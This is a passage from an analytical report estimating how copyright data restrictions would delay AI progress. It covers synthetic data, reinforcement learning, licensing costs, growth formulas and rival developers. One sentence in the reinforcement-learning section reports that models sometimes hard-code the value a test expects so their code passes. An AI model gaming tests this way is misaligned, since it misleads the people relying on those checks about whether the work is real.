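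In spring 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Synthetic Data in AI* that if synthetic data work at scale, restricting access to particular copyrighted works is "not a meaningful barrier", and the *New York Times* lawsuit would matter little for further scaling by leading developers. He also argued that the US Constitution would limit many proposed AI rules because training is a form of speech, which is even clearer when a company has generated the data itself. That constitutional argument would not help a developer in a British or German court.

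Later tests support Ball's conclusion for lawsuits over particular collections, such as a newspaper's archive, but much less for a rule that removes most of the web, because synthetic text is a poor substitute for real text as a source of everyday knowledge. His conclusion also assumes that a rule would not restrict the models that generate synthetic text. Lawmakers could restrict them too, by requiring that they also be trained only on permitted text.

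Such a clause would stop a developer from using its old models to teach new ones or write textbooks. Developers could probably still use models to rewrite existing text, because that needs only a small generator, and Comma, a competent 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on openly licensed text. This is an inference, since the generators in the rewriting tests were all trained on ordinary web text. The clause would also be hard to enforce. An auditor can ask for a book's licence, but a synthetic page has no comparable record unless the developer kept one.

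### How much of the loss comes back

In the earlier equation, lost ability is proportional to the logarithm of *m*, so if synthetic data recover a share *s* of the lost ability, the remaining multiplier is *m*^(1 − *s*). For example, if *m* is 9 and synthetic data recover half of the lost ability, the remaining multiplier is 3.

| Rule | *m* before synthetic data | Share recovered | *m* afterwards |
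|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3) | About half | 1.05 (1.0 to 1.2) |
| Permission-only | 6 (2 to 35) | About half (30% to 70%) | 2.4 (1.2 to 12) |
| Permission-only, with a clause on generators | 6 (2 to 35) | About a quarter (10% to 40%) | 4 (1.5 to 25) |
| Frozen-corpus, after one year | 1.5 | None | 2 (1.5 to 4) |

The opt-out share is little more than a guess, but it hardly matters because the loss is so small. Medicine is the exception, with an *m* of roughly 1.5 to 3, but rewriting openly available specialist documents could help. In *It's All Training*, training a model on rewritten telecommunications standards and articles raised its score on a telecoms test from 41.6% to 56.7%.

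For the permission-only rule, the middle value of 6 multiplies a factor of 4 for worse text by a factor of 1.5 for too little text. Synthetic data could remove nearly all of the second factor. Expanding the Common Pile 3.9 times gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and a 6-trillion-token run would repeat them three or four times, which is too few to do much harm.

The factor of 4 is harder to reduce because much of it reflects missing everyday knowledge. Yu and Xiong's larger model recovered 42% and 30% of the gap on the two tests that measure this best. Recovering 36% of the loss, the average of the two, would lower the factor to about 2.4. Confidence in that figure should be low, because the test used a 2-billion-parameter model and its missing text was a random sample of the web rather than the blogs and hobby pages that people rarely license. With the clause on generators, the developer could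 still make up the shortage but would recover little everyday knowledge, so *m* would remain about 4.

Under the frozen-corpus rule, synthetic data make the loss worse, because rivals can keep improving theirs. In *BeyondWeb*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on data made with DatologyAI's 2025 method matched one trained on Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, from 2024, with 2.7 times fewer tokens. If a year of better methods multiplied the 1.5 from better selection by that much, *m* would reach about 4. The two gains probably overlap, and DatologyAI was testing its own product, so 2 is a more cautious middle value. If the gap grew at the same rate for a second year, *m* would be about 4, or 16 at the top of the range, before counting any shortage of text.

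## Estimate what reinforcement learning and private data can replace

Rewriting text recovered well under half of the everyday knowledge that the permission-only rule removes. As other substitutes, a developer can train a model on the model's own scored attempts at tasks, and can buy or collect material that never appeared on the open web.

### How a model produces its own training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program can check the model's answer against the known solution to a maths problem, or run tests on its code. The program scores each of the model's many attempts, often as 1 or 0, and an update makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful ones. This takes hardly any copyrighted text, because the task may be a sentence long and the model writes the rest.

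The method fails if no attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task once in 100 attempts has about a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If it solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.3%, and nearly all of the compute goes to attempts it learns nothing from.

Reinforcement learning also fails without a good way to check answers. Sholto Douglas, who works on it at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that it suits software because code either passes its tests or doesn't, while no comparable test exists for a great essay. People can grade essays, but Douglas thinks they are poor judges of which answer is better, partly because length sways them. Tests can also mislead, since models sometimes work out which value will pass a test and write it directly into the program.

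### Why Go programs could drop human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and began with random moves. After three days of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and shogi.

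Reinforcement learning can train a Go program from scratch because even random games end with a winner, which gives the program a useful score. A language model with random parameters writes gibberish and would almost never produce a correct proof, so it needs human text before some of its attempts will succeed. The rules of Go also determine everything about the game, whereas self-play can't reveal which drugs interact badly.

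### How much recent progress it explains

Douglas said in 2025 that the biggest change of the previous year was that reinforcement learning on language models had finally worked, though he saw conclusive proof only in competitive programming and maths. Developers have since moved much more of their effort to reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data supplier, involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier.

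Nobody has published a reliable figure for reinforcement learning's share of the gains. Epoch AI says estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training, because companies disclose too little about the compute they use for it. The best clue is still Kaplan's comparison of three Claude Sonnet models, which gained ten points mostly after pretraining. But post-training also includes learning from human-written examples, so reinforcement learning accounts for an unknown part of that gain.

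Chetan Rane, Scale's head of product for this work, told Kantrowitz that models apply some of what they learn to unfamiliar situations, but with "fundamental limitations". Developers therefore pay for many separate environments, each a simulated workplace or website where a model can practise one kind of task.

### Does it work on a model with a poor corpus?

A data restriction would matter much less if reinforcement learning worked equally well whatever the model had read. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applying reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. The model saw only the final answers to maths problems, not worked solutions. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of school maths problems that the model solved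 at the first attempt from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage did not improve.

Reinforcement learning helped less on harder, competition-style problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, a model four times as large and another 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. The extra text made the gain substantially larger. A developer that lacks text on a subject may therefore have a model that is weaker on it after pretraining and also improves less with reinforcement learning.

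Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the corpus more tightly. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems with different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting appeared in pretraining only in easy two-step problems. When those problems made up 0.1% of the corpus or less, later reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 steps.

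The threshold is encouraging for substitution, but the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the amount of text matters. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens. If the amount matters, the Common Pile's 460 billion tokens have room for that much text on each of 4,600 subjects. If the share matters, even the whole web has too little text on most subjects.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a model knows every step of a solution. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that had mastered each component skill could fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples, enough for a few complete solutions to appear, made reinforcement learning effective again. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, improving significantly on a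 pretrained model can take exponentially many scored attempts. Real tasks are rarely as hard as the worst case, as Bansal and colleagues' early gains show.

None of these experiments ran the decisive test, which would apply the same reinforcement learning to a model trained on openly licensed text and to an otherwise identical model trained on web text, but they suggest how it would turn out. Openly licensed text includes plenty of code and scientific papers, so reinforcement learning should work nearly as well on the first model for programming and maths. It should do little for everyday knowledge. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six benchmarks outside maths, and maths practice left those scores essentially unchanged. Developers without data restrictions also use reinforcement learning, so it narrows the gap only where it helps the weaker model more, and these results give no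 sign that it does.

### Buying expertise and using private records

When no program can check an answer, developers pay people who can. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney was paid that rate. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, adds that about 91% of this came from developers of large models and that Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes training environments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that the six largest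 Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Experts can't write enough to replace a pretraining corpus. At $100 an hour and 1,000 tokens an hour, a trillion tokens of their prose would cost $100 billion. An hour of their time yields far more training data if they write tasks instead. A task that takes an expert ten hours to write, including a reliable marking scheme, costs $1,000, and 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each give the model 10 million tokens to learn from. That is $100 of expert time per million tokens, compared with $100,000 for prose.

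Conversations with users are a private source of text on the scale of the web. By late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were training on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. If 100 million people each typed 300 tokens a day, a developer would collect about 11 trillion tokens a year, more than the example developer's pretraining run. Much of this would be short, repetitive requests, and people mostly ask about things they don't know. But the developer can also see whether the user accepted an answer or asked again, which gives a rough score for tasks that no program can check. Under the permission-only rule, terms of service could license what users write themselves, but not the articles they paste in.

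Company records, such as support tickets and engineering logs, show how people carry out long tasks and how the work turned out, so they are useful for building reinforcement learning environments. One contract can cover a whole company's files. Confidentiality and privacy law limit what the company may sell. Buyers seldom announce these purchases, so prices are hard to judge.

### When a permission-only rule is a bill

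Publishers and platforms also sell archives. The table gives reported prices from Quartz (2026), PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*, Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* and a tracker by Everything-PR, a public-relations site. The tracker is the weakest of the four sources.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Everything-PR |
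| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Everything-PR |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Digiday |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | PYMNTS |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | About $13 million a year | Quartz |
| Financial Times and OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million a year | Quartz |
| Wiley and an unnamed technology company | $23 million | Quartz |

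Data at these prices costs far more than the compute needed to train on it. A pretraining run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 8.5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is $17 million, or about $3 for each million of the run's 6 trillion tokens. If a newspaper's archive holds 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, a licence at $25 million a year costs $2,500 per million tokens, almost 900 times the cost of the compute. Topping up the Common Pile to 6 trillion tokens at that price would cost about $14 billion a year.

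No developer would pay that for one such run, since with *m* at 2.4 the extra compute costs only $24 million. A licence is worth buying if it saves more in compute than it costs. Suppose twenty deals at $30 million a year each would bring *m* down from 2.4 to 1.8. Together they would cost $600 million a year and save 0.6 times what the developer would have spent on training without the rule. A developer with a $1 billion training budget would break even, and one with $10 billion would save $6 billion in compute. One with $100 million would save only $60 million, so it would do better to buy the extra compute.

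Under the permission-only rule, the largest developers could pay for text that someone can sell in bulk, but they would struggle to get text that nobody can. To get a trillion tokens from personal blogs of 100,000 tokens each, a developer would need 10 million agreements. If finding and signing each owner cost $100, the total would be $1 billion before any payment for the text itself. A developer can avoid this by going to a platform whose users have already given it the right to license their posts. Reddit's deal with Google, for example, covers discussions of hobbies and household problems, the kind of text that Comma's corpus lacked.

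Copyright owners come forward when the payment is large and someone has a list of their works. In Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, claimants had applied for payment on more than 92% of the works, according to Mediafax's *SUA. Acord de 1,5 miliarde de dolari aprobat*. But at the settlement's rate per book, all seven million files Anthropic downloaded would cost $21 billion. That rate compensates for piracy, so an ordinary training licence might cost far less.

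### Anthropic's claim that no price would be enough

In January 2024, Anthropic (2024) opposed music publishers' request for a court order barring it from training on their lyrics. Its lawyers argued that a developer could not license enough text for a model like Claude "at any price", because the billions of texts required have too many owners. If the law demanded licences, they wrote, "today's general-purpose AI tools simply could not exist". They dismissed other companies' licensing deals, saying those companies may have been buying access or guarding against lawsuits. The lawyers had a reason to dismiss the deals, because harm to a licensing market counts against fair use. The same brief lists licensed datasets among Claude 2's sources.

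The court never tested the claim. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that the judge refused the order in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. In April 2026, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that groups including the Authors Guild had argued in a brief that unlicensed training interferes with licences copyright owners are already signing.

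The deals since 2024 are consistent with the narrower half of the claim. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a log of deals that would total about a trillion tokens even if each covered 10 billion, a sixth of the example developer's run. Many deals don't cover training at all. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts deals for attribution or live access, in which a chatbot draws on current articles to answer users. It lists 2 in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 in 2026. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* notes that neither side said whether the agreement included training.

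Anthropic made its first news deal, with the Associated Press, in November 2026. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic 首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* reports that the deal lets Claude show live election results, and that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to get the company to negotiate. Some sites that opt out would therefore sell access to their content.

General-purpose tools can be built without unlicensed text, so the broader half of the claim is false. Comma is an example, though it is weaker than the models developers can build from the web. Without unlicensed text, such tools would have been worse, more expensive or later, and the campaigners' case for delay depends on this.

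### Who gains from a licensing duty

The law professor Michael Carrier and the policy writer Derek Slater argue that if training requires permission, only the richest companies will be able to afford it, which would lock in the dominance of firms such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is on the same side of the copyright dispute. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, stress that narrowing fair use would harm people outside the lawsuits, including researchers, artists and people with disabilities.

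Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, disagrees with Carrier and Slater and argues that rich companies already have the advantage when data are free to copy, because collecting and cleaning them is expensive. Anthropic spent "tens of millions of dollars" on scanning books to build a private dataset that smaller rivals could not match. The blog argues that enforceable rights would let specialist firms assemble datasets with the rights cleared and sell them to anyone, at several price levels.

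Both sides are right about different kinds of data. Scanning books is expensive, and a shared market could spread the cost. But Common Crawl gives away its archive of web text, and newcomers would lose that free source under a permission-only rule. The break-even calculation also supports Carrier and Slater, since a fixed fee that is worth paying with a $10 billion training budget is ruinous with a $100 million one. Incumbents would also keep their old models and their users' conversations.

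A fee that rises with revenue would change this. The Internet Licensing Collective signed Yahoo as its first licensee in November 2026. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told Digiday that its percentage fee grows with the licensee's revenue so that new companies can enter. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* also cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that such licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Yahoo's licence is for an AI search engine, so it isn't yet evidence that a collective can sell a training corpus.

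The delay depends more on how restrictions affect the leading developers than on how they affect newcomers, because an ability arrives when the first developer reaches it. If the leaders can pay for licenses, a licensing requirement may leave fewer companies at the frontier without delaying new abilities much.

### What remains of the loss

Under the permission-only rule, developers can license data from large platforms and publishers and collect more from their own users. These sources probably recover about 30% of the remaining loss, with a plausible range of 10% to 50%. This is a judgement, because nobody has trained matched models with and without this data. The same estimate applies to the other two rows that allow new data, but it is less certain there.

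| Rule | *m* before this step | *m* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1.05 (1.0 to 1.2) | 1.03 (1.0 to 1.2) |
| Permission-only | 2.4 (1.2 to 12) | 1.8 (1.1 to 9) |
| Permission-only, with a clause on generators | 4 (1.5 to 25) | 2.6 (1.2 to 18) |
| Frozen-corpus, after one year | 2 (1.5 to 4) | 3 (1.5 to 6) |

These are averages over many abilities. For programming and maths, *m* under the permission-only rule stays close to 1. Under the clause on generators, a developer could use what people type to a chatbot but not the chatbot's replies, so conversations would be less useful for training.

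The frozen-corpus rule has the opposite effect because it forbids new licences, new conversations and new tasks while rivals keep buying all three. Ho and colleagues estimate that software progress is sixfold a year, which sets a rough ceiling on the loss. If two-thirds of that progress comes from data, as in the 2026 experiment with small models, losing a year of data-driven progress gives an *m* of about 3.3. If all of it comes from data, *m* is 6. The middle value of 3 depends on the same split holding for post-training, which nobody has measured.

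## Convert the remaining loss into calendar time

After accounting for all the substitutes, the middle estimate is that a developer under the permission-only rule needs 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same ability. The delay depends on how fast the developer's effective compute grows. It is about three months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about ten months if it doubles each year.

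### A one-time loss

Call the yearly growth factor of effective compute *G*. After *t* years, a developer has *G*^*t* times the effective compute it started with. An ability that needs *N* times the starting amount therefore arrives after ln *N* / ln *G* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer that has lost data needs *m* × *N* instead, which takes (ln *N* + ln *m*) / ln *G* years. The difference is the delay in years:

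delay = ln *m* / ln *G*

*N* cancels out, so the restriction delays an ability due next spring by as much as one due in 2030, as long as *m* and *G* stay the same. If substitutes recover a share *s* of the loss, measured in logarithms, the delay shrinks to (1 − *s*) × ln *m* / ln *G*.

| *m* | *G* = 3 | *G* = 10 | *G* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
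| 12 | 27 months | 13 months | 9 months |

In the 2026 experiment that separated data from algorithms, replacing a 2025 web corpus with a 2019 one while keeping everything else the same gave an *m* of 12, which is worse than the middle estimate for any of the example rules.

The formula assumes that the developer waits for better chips and software, but the developer could instead train longer on the chips it has. With an *m* of 1.8, a three-month run would take 5.4 months and finish 2.4 months late, slightly sooner than if the developer had waited. But those chips would still be in use when the next run should start, so unless the developer has spare chips, part of the delay would shift to its next model.

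### How fast effective compute grows

*G* is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency from software, meaning algorithms and data together. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the ability scale used earlier, wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that his best guess is that software efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, counting post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

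Training compute has added little to this recently. Ho notes that it grew little over the previous year while abilities improved. A *G* of 10 is therefore a reasonable middle value.

The other two columns of the table also have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of software progress, ranging from about 3 to 4 times a year, so *G* would be about 3 if compute did not grow. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, effective compute grew some 800,000-fold in about four years, or roughly 30 times a year, because developers were also spending far more on training. Growth could be that fast again if they resumed scaling up their training runs.

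All of these estimates are based on little data. One common method tracks how much training compute models have used over time to reach a given level of ability. With it, Ho and colleagues got yearly reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they called the method quite unreliable. In one case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

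Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimate of software progress, argues that such figures could be badly biased because they treat all developers as having equally good software. Ho says the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of what one of his papers estimated. If that turned threefold yearly growth into 1.13-fold, an *m* of 2 would mean a delay of almost six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says the same criticism would cut estimated progress by about a factor of ten. If that applies to the whole 22,000-fold gain it cites for 2012 to 2023, yearly growth falls only from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold, and an *m* of 2 means a delay of one year. The six-year delay is hard to believe, since software progress that slow could not explain a year of large improvements with little extra compute.

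The delay can also be estimated without converting the loss into compute. Ho and colleagues compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that ability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year on their scale. A loss of 0.1 units, which corresponds to an *m* of about 1.8, would therefore take about three months to make up, the same as the formula gives at a *G* of 10. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both figures depend on the same small set of models.

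#### Inputs from different experiments

The values of *m* and *G* come from different experiments, so the delays calculated from them are only illustrative. Most of the evidence for *m* comes from pretraining small models, while Ho's figure for *G* includes post-training at the largest developers. Pretraining loss misses much of the progress from post-training, as Kaplan's comparison of three Claude Sonnet models showed.

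If reinforcement learning adds as much ability to a model trained on a poor corpus as to one trained on a good corpus, the gap between them stays the same size. Progress of every kind helps to close that gap, so the formula should use the total growth rate. The rate for pretraining alone would give the time needed to restore the pretrained model, which is longer. If reinforcement learning adds less to the weaker model, as in some of the experiments described earlier, the true delay is longer than the formula gives.

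The bottom row of the table shows how much the mismatch can matter. Thirteen months seems short for losing six years of improvements in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which describes the experiment, reports that data and model recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, making up a 12-fold loss would take 5.5 years.

The delay is 13 months if leading developers gain a factor of ten a year in total but only a factor of 1.51 from data. If data instead provide two-thirds of their progress, as in the experiment, losing six years of data work would delay them by about four years. The experiment's team suspects that careful data selection matters less for large models, which would make the delay shorter than four years.

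### A slower rate of progress

The frozen-corpus rule removes another year's improvement in data every year. This lowers the rate of AI progress, so the delay grows for as long as the rule lasts.

Let *d* be the yearly gain that the developer loses. Its effective compute then grows by *G*/*d* a year instead of *G*. To match what the baseline reaches in *T* years, it needs *T* × ln *G* / (ln *G* − ln *d*) years, so

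delay = *T* × ln *d* / (ln *G* − ln *d*)

If the rule removes only the gain from better selection of web text (1.51 times a year) and *G* is 10, two years of progress take about 5 months longer. The earlier middle estimate of 3 for the first year also counted lost licences, conversations, synthetic text and new tasks. The delay would be far longer if the developer lost that much every year.

| Progress due in the baseline after | Delay if *d* = 1.51 | Delay if *d* = 3 |
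|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 5 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 13 months | 4.6 years |

The one-time formula would give only 5.7 months for an *m* of 3, about half the figure in the first row, because it assumes the developer catches up at the full baseline speed. Under this rule, the developer is still losing data progress while it tries to catch up.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to compute. It measures ability by the length of task that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's research compute and the task length of its models have both grown exponentially, at nearly the same rate. In the paper's model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so a lasting slowdown in compute growth causes a lasting slowdown in task length growth.

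A licence bill that takes a constant share of the training budget reduces compute only once, after which compute grows as before. If licences cost $600 million out of a $10 billion budget, the developer has 6% less to spend on compute. At a *G* of 10, that causes a delay of about ten days.

### Progress has sped up

*G* has changed over time. For a rule starting in 2027, the acceleration since late 2025 matters more than the one Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

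METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase.

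If a developer makes two years' progress in one year, its effective compute grows by a factor of *G*² that year instead of *G*. Since ln *G*² is 2 × ln *G*, every delay in the first table halves, as do the estimates for the two example rules that cause a one-time loss.

| Rule | *m* | Delay at *G* = 10 | Delay at twice that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1.03 (1.0 to 1.2) | 5 days (0 to 4 weeks) | 2 days (0 to 2 weeks) |
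| Permission-only | 1.8 (1.1 to 9) | 3 months (2 weeks to 11 months) | 1.5 months (1 week to 6 months) |
| Permission-only, with a clause on generators | 2.6 (1.2 to 18) | 5 months (4 weeks to 15 months) | 2.5 months (2 weeks to 8 months) |

These are delays for a developer that obeys the rule, and the ranges reflect only the uncertainty in *m*.

A full doubling is probably too fast for the whole industry. It would raise *G* from 10 to 100, twice the top of Ho's range. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At 1.4, *G* would be about 25 and the middle delay for the permission-only rule would be a little over two months. Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found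 most informative.

Under the frozen-corpus rule, whether faster AI progress shortens the delay depends on whether data work has sped up too. If the yearly gain from data stays at 1.51 while everything else accelerates, the delay after two years falls from about 5 months to 2.4 months. If data work has sped up as much as the rest, the delay does not shrink.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a much sharper change at OpenAI, where pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Making up a 0.02 increase in loss from a data restriction would take about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

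That sevenfold difference should not go straight into the table, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and a permission-only rule would leave developers with plenty of code. OpenAI also points out that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, smaller improvements in loss correspond to larger gains in ability. A gap of 0.02 might therefore matter more now than in 2023.

#### Why the cause of the speed-up matters

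Suppose a restriction set a developer back 3.6 months at the old pace, and then progress doubled in speed. If the speedup came from something outside the developer's control, such as a new generation of chips, both the restricted developer and its unrestricted counterpart would speed up on the same date. The gap in ability would stay the same size, but closing it would take 1.8 months.

If the acceleration came from AI doing research, each developer would speed up only when its own models became good enough to help. The restricted developer would reach that point 3.6 months late and stay 3.6 months late afterwards. The delay would be shorter from the start if it were imposed after the acceleration.

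METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to make use of faster researchers. The example rules would start after this speed-up, so the shorter delays are the better starting point. If AI causes most of any further speed-up, those delays should not shrink much more.

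### When a rule ends

If the permission-only rule lasted from January 2027 to January 2029 and set developers back three months, an ability due in June 2028 would arrive in September 2028, but one due in June 2029 would probably arrive on time.

Chips and algorithms would have kept improving while the rule was in force. In the experiment with small models, gains from better recipes barely depended on the corpus, so methods that developers found while training on licensed text should also work on web text. Once the rule ended, a developer could train a new model on the full corpus, which would return *m* to 1 and remove nearly all of the delay within about one training run. A developer that expected the rule to end could hold back its largest run until then.

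After two years of the frozen-corpus rule, with a yearly loss of 1.51, a developer would be a factor of 2.3 behind, or about 4.3 months at a *G* of 10. Once the rule ended, it could immediately use new web text, because archives such as Common Crawl would have kept collecting it. It could also use saved conversations with its users, since the rule forbids using new data but not storing it. Expert-written tasks and better filters would take longer to produce. If the developer recovered half the loss right away, measured in logarithms, it would still be about two months behind until it rebuilt the rest.

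Weaker models might also have slowed the developer's research while the rule was in force, and ending the rule would not recover the lost discoveries. But if a shortage of text pushed researchers to find methods that extract more from each token, those methods might still help with the full corpus. The developer could then end up ahead of where it would have been without the rule, unless the work took researchers away from something equally useful.

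### Signs of a bad conversion

Several common mistakes turn a reasonable estimate of *m* into a misleading number of months.

- The estimate treats a one-time loss as a lower growth rate. An *m* of 1.8 costs about three months at a *G* of 10. Dividing each year's growth by 1.8 instead would delay five years of progress by about 21 months.
- The estimate treats a percentage of data as a percentage of speed. The opt-out rule removes about 8% of the tokens, but if progress were 8% slower, five years of it would take five months longer. The estimate from *m* is about five days.
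- The estimate subtracts substitutes twice. The 1.8 already allows for synthetic text, reinforcement learning and private data, so multiplying its delay by (1 − *s*) again would make the rule look weaker than it is.
- The estimate uses a growth rate from one period for a rule in another. A rate from before the recent speed-up will make a rule that starts in 2027 look more effective.
- The estimate applies an average *m* to every ability. Under the permission-only rule, *m* for programming is close to 1, so AI that writes software might arrive almost on time even if general knowledge came months late.

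## Count the developers the rule does not bind

The permission-only rule delays a developer that obeys it by about three months. But some developers will escape the rule, and the world gets an ability when the first developer reaches it. As a rule of thumb, the world's frontier slips by no more than the gap between the restricted leader and the nearest unbound developer:

frontier delay = the smaller of *L* and *g*

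*L* is the leader's own delay, and *g* is how far the nearest unbound developer trails the leader.

Suppose the leader would have reached some ability in January 2028, with an unbound rival four months behind. If a restriction delays the leader by nine months, the rival gets there in May and the leader in October. The frontier is delayed by four months, and the rival takes a five-month lead. If the restriction delayed the leader by only three months, the leader would still get there first, in April.

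Amodei sets the same limit on any deliberate slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

If a court order binds one American company, its nearest unbound rival is probably another American company. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a lawsuit against one of them can hardly delay the frontier by more than that. If a rule binds every American developer, the nearest unbound rivals are Chinese.

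### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

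Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average in 2026, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A US government agency put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

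The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

Release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

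Raschka's figure also measures how long ago closed models reached Kimi's current level, but the rule of thumb depends on how long a rival would take to reach the next one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on his index against Kimi's 337, so the closed models gained 31 points in at most 93 days. If open-weight models improved half as fast, they would need about six months to reach 368.

A fair range for *g* is three to nine months, with seven as a middle value. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter limits on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against copying could widen the gap to nine months.

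### When rivals slow down too

The rule of thumb assumes that the rival keeps its pace when the leader slows. But Chinese developers train on American models' answers, read American research and buy training tasks that American companies paid for first. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

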